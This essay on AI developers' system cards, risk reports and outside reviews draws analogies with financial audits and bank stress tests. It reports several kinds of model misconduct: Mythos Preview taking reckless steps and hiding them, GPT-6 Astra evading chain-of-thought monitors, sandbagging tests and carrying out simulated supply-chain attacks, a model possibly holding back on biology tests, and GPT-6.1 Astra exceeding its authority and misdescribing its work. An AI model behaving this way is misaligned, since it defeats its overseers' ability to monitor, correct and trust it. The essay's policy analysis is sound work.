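The Mythos Preview system card gave outsiders survey results they could otherwise have learned only through a leak. Anthropic asked 18 people whether the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. One said yes, and four thought it had a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on the software around it.

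The survey is still weak evidence. Even if the 18 respondents were a random sample of staff, one yes would be consistent with a true share anywhere from almost zero to about 27%. Anthropic suspected that follow-up discussions with respondents would lower the numbers, as they had for the previous model, but it did not hold them this time.

Anthropic also disclosed that its staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview. It later explained that the figure came from an informal Slack poll of 130 volunteers. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that a real fourfold gain would speed up overall AI progress by a factor of about 1.75. The speedup would be smaller than the productivity gain because progress also depends on computing power.

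Anthropic was much more cautious in its own conversion, and thought that doubling the pace of progress would take a roughly 40-fold gain in productivity. If progress rises with productivity raised to a fixed power, Anthropic's figures imply that a fourfold gain would speed up progress by only about 1.3 times. Outsiders learned something from the poll, but their conclusions about AI progress depended at least as much on how they converted the answer into a pace of progress.

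The card's index scores prompted more speculation. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic calculated its own version, using internal tests as well as public ones, and fitted straight lines to the scores of successive models. Its estimate of how much progress had accelerated depended heavily on where the faster line began:

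| Where the faster trend begins | Points per year before | Points per year after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 times |

An outside analyst used these figures to estimate Mythos Preview's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, and time horizons had been doubling about every three months. At 4.28 times the normal pace, the two months between the models would amount to 8.6 months of normal progress, or almost three doublings, which gives about 87 hours.

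Reading the scores directly from Anthropic's chart gives a lower time-horizon estimate of 48 hours. Mythos Preview scored about eight points above Opus 4.6, a gain that would previously have taken six months, enough for the time horizon to double twice. Both estimates also assume that time horizons keep rising in step with the index.

The analyst admitted completely failing to anticipate such fast progress. Others were better prepared, because a leak had already suggested that Anthropic was building a class of models larger than Opus, and Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since February 24, six weeks before the card appeared. Independent researchers could not have calculated the index until Anthropic gave them access to the model.

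Nine days later, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which was only one point above the old trend according to its system card. Mythos Preview had been 5.8 points above the same trend, or about five months ahead of it. The Opus 4.7 result gave outsiders reason to doubt that all of Anthropic's models would now improve faster. But Opus 4.7 was the weaker model, so its result could not show whether progress in the most capable models was still accelerating.

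Anthropic attributed the jump to causes other than AI speeding up its research, but declined to give details. It also said it was less confident than for any earlier model that AI was not yet dramatically accelerating its work. Outsiders therefore knew the size of the jump fairly precisely but not its cause, which mattered more for predicting the next one.

Some of the most useful information in the card was qualitative. In a passage that a forum user reposted as *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic described rare cases in which the model took reckless measures to finish a difficult task. Earlier versions sometimes seemed to hide what they had done. Anthropic noticed this partly because its staff used the model widely, often with less supervision than they had given earlier models.

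### When a surprise becomes the expected result

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) also reports findings that outsiders could hardly have established. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before answering, and it found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors in sabotage tasks. OpenAI has generally shown customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, so they could not have repeated these experiments.

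Two months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, his review of the new card on thezvi, Mowshowitz called this "the expected baseline", though he was still alarmed. He had also expected the model to be OpenAI's best at hacking and to reach the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. But he thought it had made a huge jump in speeding up the training of a small language model.

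Mowshowitz is one unusually attentive reader, and people often overestimate how well they would have predicted a result they have just seen. Still, his reaction suggests that readers of one system card can predict part of the next.

He also skipped many passages because they looked exactly as he expected, though he thought they still needed to be in the card in case something later went wrong.

### Cards that give outsiders little

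Anthropic's and OpenAI's cards are far more detailed than most. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models as of January 11, 2026 on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. These are open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

| What the developer provided | Models, out of 500 | Share |
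|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| A stated license | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| A policy on acceptable uses | 106 | 21.2% |

Three-quarters of the models had some safety information, but it was often just a general disclaimer, such as a warning that the model may produce harmful content. Readers could have guessed that about any language model. Chae and colleagues object that such warnings leave out how the developer tested the model, how the model failed and what kinds of attack weakened its safeguards.

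Developers also rarely disclosed in any standard way whether they had trained a model on another model's output. Only they can know this, and a model trained this way may have inherited the other model's safety problems.

More popular models were no better documented. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related keywords a card contained, and the developer's identity mattered much more. If users were rewarding openness, as the unraveling argument predicts, one would expect more popular models to be better documented. But keywords are a crude measure, since a vague disclaimer can contain as many as a detailed test report. Most of the 500 models are also probably too small for SB 53 to cover, so the study is better evidence about what developers do without a mandate than about cards for frontier models.

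Frontier cards have a different gap, in what they disclose about how developers use models inside the company. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU's code of practice specifies what developers should reveal about this use. They propose 15 questions: four about the models' capabilities, three about how staff use them, three about safeguards and five about governance. The questions include how long models work without human direction and what share of the changes to a company's training systems a human expert reviews.

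Their paper is a proposal and does not measure how many cards already answer these questions. The GPT-6 Astra card answers them in part. In the section on internal deployment, OpenAI explains that it encrypts the model, monitors all runs in which the model uses tools, can call in people to stop a run, and had paused work that did not meet its new rules. But the section gives no figures for how long the models work alone or how much of their work people check, so outsiders cannot judge how much depends on the monitoring.

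Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that publishing how much computing power a company devotes to internal use could reveal its research strategy or push competitors to automate their own research faster. They suggest that companies publish summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. They also count publicly available models as internally deployed when staff use them for sensitive work, so their questions cover more than a company's secret models.

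### How developers choose what to show

A developer chooses its own tests, so it can give a misleading impression with accurate numbers. Suppose two models are equally good at resisting attacks, and each fails on a random 10% of them. The developer collects the attacks that succeeded against the older model and tries them on both. The older model resists none of them and the newer one resists about 90%, even though neither is safer.

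Some results in the GPT-6 Astra card may partly reflect this effect. OpenAI used attacks it had designed to fool earlier models, and warned readers to expect lower scores from those models. Half of the attacks came from a system that OpenAI had not used to train Astra. This helps show that Astra had not just learned to resist familiar attacks, but it does not remove the bias against the older models.

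A broad description can also obscure conflicting results. OpenAI described Astra as "better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute tested both models in simulated hacking scenarios. Astra carried out a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

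Both results may be right. The institute ran its tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and Astra may have behaved differently because it identified the test as a likely simulation. A model can also follow instructions more closely in ordinary coding yet act more recklessly when someone asks it to hack. But a reader who saw only the summary would not have learned that the model might be more reckless when hacking.

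OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra included conflicting results on dangerous biology. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's own tests showed very little progress, while the outside tester Sequitur Research found large improvements and another, SecureBio, found both gains and losses. He suspected that the model had recognized some of the tests and held back. Readers could consider this explanation only because OpenAI had published outside results that conflicted with its own.

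Developers also choose the comparisons. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares the hacking scores of several laboratories' models in one table, but notes in a footnote that each laboratory's models faced different tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* supports some of its claims with LifeVal and GDPval v2, two tests that OpenAI created. Both documents are launch announcements, which readers expect to be somewhat promotional. System cards have subtler problems. OpenAI may retest later versions of its older models, and it advises readers not to compare the new scores directly with those in earlier cards.

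System cards can change after publication. OpenAI listed six updates to the GPT-6 Astra card in its first four weeks, including corrected scores on a health test that OpenAI had set up incorrectly. Anthropic amended the Mythos Preview card after one day and removed a quotation that had come from a different model. Readers might never notice such corrections without the change logs that both companies published.

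System cards published at release describe only models that the developer decided to release. Eastern Eye reports that OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authority or describe its work accurately. Someone who read only the release reports that SB 53 requires would miss one of the company's most informative failures.

### When bad news is stronger evidence

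A reader who knows that developers choose which results to publish should interpret good and bad news differently. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model has a serious flaw. A test detects the flaw in 80% of flawed models and raises a false alarm for 10% of sound ones.

If the developer commits to one test and publishes the result, a pass lowers the reader's estimate of the chance that the model is flawed to 18%, because 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9) = 0.18. A failure raises it to 89%. If the developer instead runs five independent versions and publishes only the best result, a flawed model will pass at least one of them 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), and a sound model almost always will.

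| What the developer publishes | Estimated chance of a flaw after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The result of one test chosen in advance | 18% | 89% |
| The best result of five tests | 40% | Over 99% |

If a developer runs five tests and publishes only the best result, a pass is weak reassurance, while a failure means the model failed all five. Real tests of the same model tend to share weaknesses, so the difference would usually be smaller. The reader also has to guess how many tests the developer ran.

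Bad news should get this extra weight only if the developer would have preferred to leave it out. Astra's improved ability to evade monitoring is a good example, since it weakens a safeguard that OpenAI relies on and is hard to turn into a selling point. Mythos Preview's hacking ability is a less clear example, because it frightened people but also showed customers and investors how capable the model was.

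The test must also be one that a sound model would rarely fail. In Anthropic's blackmail scenario, models from several companies failed most of the time, so another model's failure would do little to distinguish it from them. A favorable result can be strong evidence if outsiders can easily repeat the test, because they would soon catch a developer that exaggerated its score.

A mandate could therefore make good news more informative. If a law fixed the test in advance and required the developer to publish the result, a pass would lower the reader's estimate to 18% instead of 40%. SB 53 leaves the choice of tests to the developer. Its ban on misleading statements might cover a company that published one pass and withheld four failures, but the state would first have to find out about the other four tests.

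## What outside auditors add

An outside reviewer with access to a developer's records could find failed tests that the developer left out of its disclosures. Few outsiders have had that access at AI companies, so there is little direct evidence of how much reviewers find. Auditors and bank examiners have had similar access to other companies for decades, and economists have measured how much investors learned from their findings.

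### British audit reports

An auditor's report on a company's accounts used to give little more than a verdict on whether they were sound. In June 2013, Britain's Financial Reporting Council told auditors of large listed companies to also list the risks of material misstatement that had most affected their work, meaning the places where the accounts were most likely to contain a serious error. In its 2014 report on the broker ICAP, for example, PricewaterhouseCoopers explained that it had focused on goodwill, the value recorded for acquired businesses beyond their identifiable assets, partly because the amount was large.

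Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of adopting an expanded auditor's report in the United Kingdom*, compared companies that adopted the expanded report with companies that kept the old format, over the four years around the change. They found no evidence that the expanded report significantly affected audit fees or how investors reacted when the reports came out.

Accounting researchers then tested whether investors had not reacted because they needed more time, because the risks were irrelevant, or because they already knew about them. Share returns over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months showed no sign of a delayed response. The risks did not seem irrelevant either, because they were related to how investors valued the companies. But the companies had already disclosed many of the same risks themselves in earlier earnings announcements, annual reports and calls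 with analysts.

The council had announced the rule less than four months before it took effect, so companies had little time to publish the risks first. Only one auditor in the sample had listed such risks early. Investors therefore seem to have learned about the risks from ordinary reporting rather than from companies' preparations for the rule.

The sample was also large enough to detect small effects. Over the three trading days around a report's release, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an average price change of about 0.19% for each additional risk. For risks that nobody seemed to have disclosed before, it could have detected a change of about 0.3%, but it found none. Earlier disclosure by the company therefore can't fully explain the lack of a price reaction. Investors may have learned of the seemingly new risks elsewhere, or those risks may have been minor.

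Auditors also used these reports to tell investors where they had looked, which is much less informative than what they found. An investor who knows that PricewaterhouseCoopers examined ICAP's goodwill still doesn't know whether the figure was too high. If an AI reviewer only listed the topics it had covered, its report would probably have as little effect.

Some evidence suggests that the change did help people who knew less to begin with. *Are Auditor and Audit Committee Report Changes Useful to Investors?*, a study of the same period in Britain, found that the gap between better-informed and worse-informed investors narrowed significantly, and narrowed more at companies about which investors had less information. This can happen without a change in share price. If well-informed investors already know about a risk, their trading has already moved the price, and a report that tells everyone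 else will not move it again. However, the council changed the reports of companies' audit committees at around the same time, so the changes to auditors' reports may not explain all of the narrowing.

### Whether bank examiners or investors know first

American bank examiners can see much that investors cannot, such as the payment histories of individual loans. In the 1990s, the Federal Reserve inspected the companies that owned large banks about once a year and gave each a confidential rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

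*Comparing Market and Supervisory Assessments of Bank Performance* (Berger, Davies and Flannery, 2000) compares the government's assessments of banks with those of investors and bond-rating agencies. One test was whether one group's past assessments helped predict another's later ones. If a government examiner's rating in March helps predict a bond agency's rating in September, even after accounting for the agency's own March rating, the examiner probably knew something that the agency had not yet learned.

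Berger and colleagues found that bank examiners and bond-rating agencies each had information that would have helped the other. Examiners' ratings and share prices were much less closely related. Examiners generally predicted changes in a bank's later performance less accurately than share or bond prices did, unless they had recently inspected the bank in person.

Examiners therefore seem to gain an advantage from being inside a bank and lose it as their information ages. Krainer and Lopez found in *How Might Financial Market Information Be Used for Supervisory Purposes?* that the prices of banks' shares and bonds signaled changes in examiners' ratings up to a year ahead. They noted that the Federal Reserve had by then begun keeping staff permanently at large, complex banks.

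In *Using Securities Market Information for Bank Supervisory Monitoring*, Krainer and Lopez (2008) used 3,010 ratings of 1,034 companies from 1990 to 1998 to test whether adding market prices to examiners' existing figures would help them forecast rating changes. Investors and examiners each had some information that the other lacked. Adding prices hardly changed overall accuracy, but it identified some downgrades that the examiners' figures had missed and also produced more false alarms.

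The advantage may also depend on whether the news is good or bad. *Regulator Use of Market Data*, by Curry, Elmer and Fissel, cites a 1998 study by Berger and Davies, which found that investors anticipated upgrades in examiners' ratings but lagged behind downgrades, as one would expect if banks publicize good results and keep quiet about bad ones. The paper also cites evidence that some banks leave bad loans out of their reported losses until examiners make them correct the figures.

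DeYoung, Flannery and colleagues (2001), in *The Information Content of Bank Exam Ratings and Subordinated Debt Prices*, likewise found that examinations produced new information relevant to a bank's value. According to Krainer and Lopez, this information took several quarters to reach bond prices.

Not every study agrees. Curry and colleagues cite one in which the share prices of failing banks signaled trouble 38 weeks before regulators began the decisive examination, and another in which regulators seem to have known first. Inspectors probably add the most information when they have visited recently and the company has bad news to hide. If the same is true of AI, a yearly review of a developer that releases a model every two months will be out of date for much of the year.

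### The 2009 stress test

Because examiners keep their ratings confidential, these studies cannot show how much investors would learn from published ratings. In 2009, during the financial crisis, the US government examined the 19 largest bank holding companies and did publish the results.

The 19 companies held about two-thirds of the country's bank assets. Each estimated its losses over the next two years in a severe recession. Examiners then challenged the estimates, asked for more confidential information and made their own projections. They used these projections to calculate each bank's shortfall, the additional capital it would need to absorb the losses and still meet the government's standard. Ten banks had shortfalls, ranging from $0.6 billion at PNC to $33.9 billion at Bank of America.

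*The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, 2010) reports how investors responded at four points. The table gives average abnormal returns for the 18 banks with listed shares, weighted toward larger banks.

| Event | Nine banks with a shortfall | Nine banks without one |
|---|---|---|
| Government announces the test (February 9–11) | +1.2% | −0.4% |
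| Officials explain what will happen to weak banks (February 23–25) | +16.8% | −0.1% |
| Federal Reserve publishes its method (April 23–27) | +2.4% | +0.5% |
| Government publishes the results (May 6–8) | +10.1% | −2.2% |

In late February, Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke told Congress that he saw no reason to nationalize banks that did badly, and the Treasury set out the terms on which they could get public money. This was good news only for banks that might need help. Shares in the banks later found to have shortfalls rose sharply, while shares in the others barely moved, so investors had largely worked out which banks were weak more than two months before the government named them.

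Investors knew less about how weak those banks were. Their combined shortfall was $75 billion, while forecasters had expected $100 billion to $200 billion. That may be why the weak banks' shares rose when the government published what looked like bad news.

To test this bank by bank, Peristiani and colleagues needed a measure of the shortfall investors had expected at each one. They used the rise in each bank's share price in late February, reasoning that investors would have been most relieved about the banks they thought weakest. After adjusting for this rise, they found that banks with larger shortfalls had lower returns when the results came out. The shortfall and the February rise together explained about 62% of the differences in returns between banks. The shortfall alone explained essentially none, so if the researchers had ignored expectations, they would have concluded that the results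 contained no news.

Eighteen banks is a small sample, and the February price rise measures investors' expectations only indirectly. Peristiani and colleagues also used pre-crisis data to estimate how each bank's shares normally moved with the market. Weak banks' shares had since become more volatile, so some of their "abnormal" returns may have been ordinary for 2009.

Later tests suggest that the result was not limited to the crisis. In *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2015) examined nine dates through 2015 on which the Federal Reserve published stress-test information. Average returns were positive on some dates and negative on others, so they measured the size of price movements regardless of direction, as Beaver did in 1968. They found larger movements than usual around most of the dates. Investors learned most about the riskier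 and more indebted banks.

In the 2009 stress test, the government improved on ordinary bank examinations by testing all the participating banks at the same time, against the same recession, and publishing its method and a figure for each bank. Similar detail could help AI specialists, who may have a fair idea of which developers have weak safeguards but be unable to tell how weak they are. A review that called the risk at every developer "low" would not help them much.

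### METR's review of Anthropic's February report

A section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Anthropic gave METR the report and some unpublished material to review.

In its May review, METR agreed that the risk was very low but did not think Anthropic's evidence was enough to show it. If it had relied only on the evidence in the original report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. Events since the release of Opus 4.6 reassured it. METR's own tests had indicated that the model could not do the necessary research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in any of them.

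Much of the criticism concerned Anthropic's survey of its staff about the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options and poorly framed questions. METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to questions like these. METR also objected that the report overlooked how a model that greatly sped up AI research could contribute to a catastrophe even if people still did part of the work.

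METR also found a counting error. One person had not answered a question, and Anthropic's summary counted the missing answer as a "no".

The error probably made little difference to what the survey could prove, because a survey this small is weak evidence either way. Suppose that none of 18 people, the number Anthropic asked about Mythos Preview, says that a model can replace a researcher. If they are a random sample, the true share of staff who think so could still be as high as about 18.5%. Removing one "no" raises that limit to about 19.5%. If the missing answer would have been "yes", the limit rises to 27%.

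How much of the review was new depended on the reader:

- Anthropic's staff already knew their own evidence, but had apparently missed the counting error. They also received advice on improving the survey and on other evidence that might give earlier warning.
- Outside specialists could have criticized the small survey themselves, and METR's test results were already public. They would have struggled to find the counting error from Anthropic's summary alone.
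- General readers learned that a specialist organization accepted the company's conclusion for reasons that were partly different from the company's own.

The review therefore provided little new information about the danger from Opus 4.6 and rather more about the quality of Anthropic's reporting. Readers who had assumed that Anthropic would publish a conclusion only when its own evidence clearly supported it now had a reason to check whether that was true of the company's next report.

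METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* has two versions. One assesses the report as METR first received it, and the other accounts for changes METR expected Anthropic to make. METR recommends reading the original version. Without it, a later reader might see only a corrected risk report and a milder review, and underestimate how much METR contributed.

METR's review came out about three months after the report. By then Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, which was more capable than any model the review covered. The delay gave METR better evidence about Opus 4.6 but made the review less useful to anyone deciding what to do about Anthropic's newest model.

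### An assessment of four developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an attempt at something closer to the stress test, assesses how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally between February 16 and March 16.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' full reasoning. The companies also shared unpublished information about what the models could do, how fast they were improving, and how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which of their confidential information METR could disclose, it wrote a public report on all four.

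METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started operating on a small scale without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made that very hard to stop.

Outsiders could not have established this by testing public products, because it depended on unreleased models and each company's monitoring. METR also assessed the companies at a set time rather than when they released a model, so its report covered systems for which SB 53 requires no public document.

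The four companies had no right to approve the final report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made small corrections and additions in response to their comments. Under some earlier agreements, METR had needed a company's approval to publish.

But a company could withdraw unannounced at any point before it approved the use of its confidential information, so readers know that four companies stayed to the end but can't tell whether a fifth began and left. The companies could also remove or anonymize confidential details about themselves. METR promised to tell readers about a removal only if it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledged that some interesting supporting details had been removed without notice.

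The report states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. This is more reassuring than the same statement from a developer, because METR had seen the missing text. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment of what was important.

METR acknowledged that it depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected how it designed the exercise and how hard it argued over redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that were not very relevant to its main conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

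The 2009 stress test was informative largely because it let investors compare banks. They had already identified the weak ones but lacked a figure for each. Readers of METR's report learned a good deal about the industry but much less about how, say, Meta's monitoring compared with Google's. Each company learned more about its own position from its private report than the public did. The government could publish results for each bank because the banks had to take part, whereas METR would have risked a company leaving if it had done the same.

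### The terms reviewers work under

By late 2026, some companies were giving outside reviewers better access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its embedded assessors.

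| Arrangement | Access | Who decides whether to publish | What the company can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's four-company exercise, early 2026 | Best internal models, full reasoning and confidential information | METR, though a company could first withdraw | Could remove or anonymize its confidential information |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Similar to an employee's, for six people | METR; Anthropic has no veto | Can require narrow redactions |
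| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR's | More limited rights to publish | Depends on the evaluator's terms |
| OpenAI's four assessors, from November | Within a scope agreed with each one | The assessors | Can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

Permanent access should help keep reviewers' knowledge from going out of date, as bank examiners' knowledge did between visits. But the comparison is incomplete because an AI developer invites its reviewers and agrees on the terms with them, while a bank cannot refuse an examiner.

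The right to block a report matters less than it may seem if everyone knows that a review is taking place. Suppose readers think there is a 30% chance that a developer has a serious safety problem. A reviewer would find 70% of such problems and never raises a false alarm. A clean report lowers the readers' estimate to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.7), or about 11%. If the reviewer finds a problem and the developer blocks the report, what readers conclude depends on what they know about the review:

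| Situation | Readers' estimate when the reviewer finds a problem |
|---|---|
| The reviewer can publish | 100% |
| The developer blocks the report, and readers knew to expect one | 100% |
| The developer blocks the report, and readers know only that half of developers have a reviewer | 42% |

Companies could leave METR's exercise unannounced, so readers could not tell a developer with bad news from one with nothing to publish, as in Dye's model. This made the option valuable to a company with something to hide. Anthropic and OpenAI partly gave it up by publicly naming their reviewers, since people will now ask what happened if no report appears.

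Letting companies ask for delays brings back some of the doubt. A report that is three months late may contain bad news, or the company may just need time to fix a security flaw before criminals read about it. Readers would find a delay easier to interpret if the company had to announce it and set an end date.

Redactions are harder to deal with than a blocked report because a redacted report can still look complete. They can also remove the most informative evidence, as Mowshowitz's account of METR's November investigation shows.

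Payment can also affect a reviewer's independence. METR says that the companies it works with have provided access and tokens (the units used to measure model use), which it uses for research as well as evaluations. A reviewer that takes no fee may still avoid offending a company whose models it needs for other work. Brundage and colleagues recommend requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships with developers, and a waiting period for people moving between a developer and an auditor. They also want ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

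### How much assurance a review gives

Two reviewers may both report finding no serious problem, even if one spent a week testing a public product and the other spent six months inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers know how much confidence to place in such a finding.

| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best practice of the time; relies heavily on information from the company and mainly covers particular systems | Recommended starting point for all frontier AI |
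| 2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's word, and an assessment of risk across the whole company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust, and broader checks of systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's four-company exercise had some features of the second level, since it covered whole companies and used a lot of confidential information. But METR depended on the companies for much of what it knew about their monitoring. In its May review, METR examined only one section of one report, largely by checking whether the evidence supported the argument.

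Even the best review available in 2026 therefore could not rule out that a developer had deceived the reviewer, which limits how reassuring a clean report can be. In the example above, the reviewer finds 70% of serious problems. If a dishonest developer hid its problems well enough to reduce that to 20%, a clean report would lower readers' estimate of the chance of a serious problem only from 30% to about 26%.

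Brundage and colleagues would also let auditors choose their own measures instead of only checking the tests a company has selected, which would make it harder for a developer to publish the one favorable result out of five. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and they want the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions change. METR, for example, would have stated plainly that its conclusion about Opus 4.6 did not extend to a more capable model.

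### California's approach to verification

California has begun by regulating auditors rather than requiring audits. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given the public a way to report auditor misconduct. Registration could help readers judge whether an auditor is reputable, but it provides no information about developers that do not hire one.

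In its original form, SB 813, another bill from 2025, would have let state-approved private organizations certify developers that met their standards. To encourage developers to take part, the bill would have given certified developers some protection in court if someone sued over harm caused by their models. Developers might look for the most lenient certifier, and the legal protection would give them more reason to do so.

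Brundage and colleagues suggest two remedies for that. Auditors would work on standard terms, making it harder for a company to shop for a favorable auditor. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises the auditors of American listed companies.

Neither bill, as introduced, would have forced a reluctant developer to accept a review. In September 2026, Newsom went further and asked experts to consider mandatory verification. Experts advising the state addressed independent verification in their recommendations that November. If reviews were mandatory, readers would expect a report on every developer, so a missing one would be a warning sign.

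## What one 2026 risk report and its outside review revealed

In 2026, several groups with very different access tried to determine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave its answer in its August risk report, worded differently in the public version and a private one. METR published its own answer on November 5. Each answer has a date and a known audience, so it is possible to see fairly directly what the risk report and the outside review added.

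Faster AI research brings new dangers sooner and leaves people less time to prepare for them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risk, sets a threshold at which automating AI research doubles the pace of progress. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz's review on thezvi of the August report, quotes the company's explanation that a doubling is an early warning. The company most fears a feedback loop that multiplies the effective scale of AI development by between a thousand and ten billion within a year.

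Anthropic also plans to have certain safeguards ready by the time its models reach the threshold, including much stronger security and complete logs of all critical AI development. The company's stated plans therefore depend on whether the speedup is slightly below or slightly above two.

### Two versions of the August report

Outsiders already had some evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had reported that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but was much worse at judging which goals to pursue. Anthropic had also disclosed that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024.

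In July, the METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) estimated what the code figure implied for research output. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research. But if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output in every economic model Kwa tried. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed.

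The public risk report came out on August 14. Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It added that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code it merged, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

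The two versions therefore gave the same best guess but expressed different levels of certainty. Suppose Anthropic privately saw a 40% chance that the speedup was more than twofold. Someone who took the public sentence literally might have put that chance at 5%. A rule against false statements would be hard to apply here, because the public sentence matched the company's central estimate.

METR read both the public and private versions of the report. Using figures from the private version, it calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

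On other subjects, the public report contained a lot of new information. Mowshowitz had been skeptical of periodic risk reports, but he found almost all of this one's 186 pages meaningfully new and changed his mind. Anthropic revealed that it had an internal model, Model 2, that it did not plan to release and that was somewhat more capable than its best released model. It also admitted mistakes, such as letting agents with access to sensitive resources run without monitoring.

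One new result directly relevant to research came from CoBench, a test Anthropic built from problems its own staff had solved. It excluded problems that Mythos Preview could already diagnose reliably. Model 2 found the root cause of 62.8% of the remaining problems, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thought a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. No outsider could have run this test, because both the problems and the model were secret.

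Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising*, 2026). Mowshowitz became somewhat less confident that the risk was low, because he had expected Anthropic to have stronger arguments. A report that concludes the risk is low can therefore make readers more worried if they expected better arguments for that conclusion.

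### What each audience could know

In September, Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* explains that "leads" means completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while people oversee the work.

The 26% share alone doesn't show how much faster staff work. If all tasks took equally long and the 26% no longer needed any human time, staff would finish the work about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). The true gain could be smaller, because people still oversee those tasks, or larger, because AI also helps with most of the others.

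Anthropic then estimated the speedup in system cards for two new models. The Claude Opus 5.5 card, published about six weeks before METR's report, put it at 1.5 times or more, and the Claude Haiku 5.5 card put it at 1.7 times.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Answer | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 8 | Kwa's calculation | Coding agents more than double a researcher's output | Anyone |
| August 14 | Public risk report | AI speeds up research, but by less than 2 times | Anyone |
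| August | Private risk report | Just below 2 times, plausibly more | Anthropic, and METR during its review |
| September | Anthropic's automation figures | Claude leads 26% of the work | Anyone |
| Late September | Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times | Anyone |
| Autumn | Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times | Anyone |
| November 5 | METR's public assessment | Progress about 2 times as fast as before; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising | Anyone |
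| November | METR's full assessment, about 100 pages | The same conclusion, with the evidence | Anthropic and METR |

The public figures rose over the autumn, but an attentive outsider who had read the system cards would have arrived at 1.7 before METR published anything. METR's report added little to that reader's knowledge of the headline number. It mostly added information about whether the acceleration would last and what had caused it.

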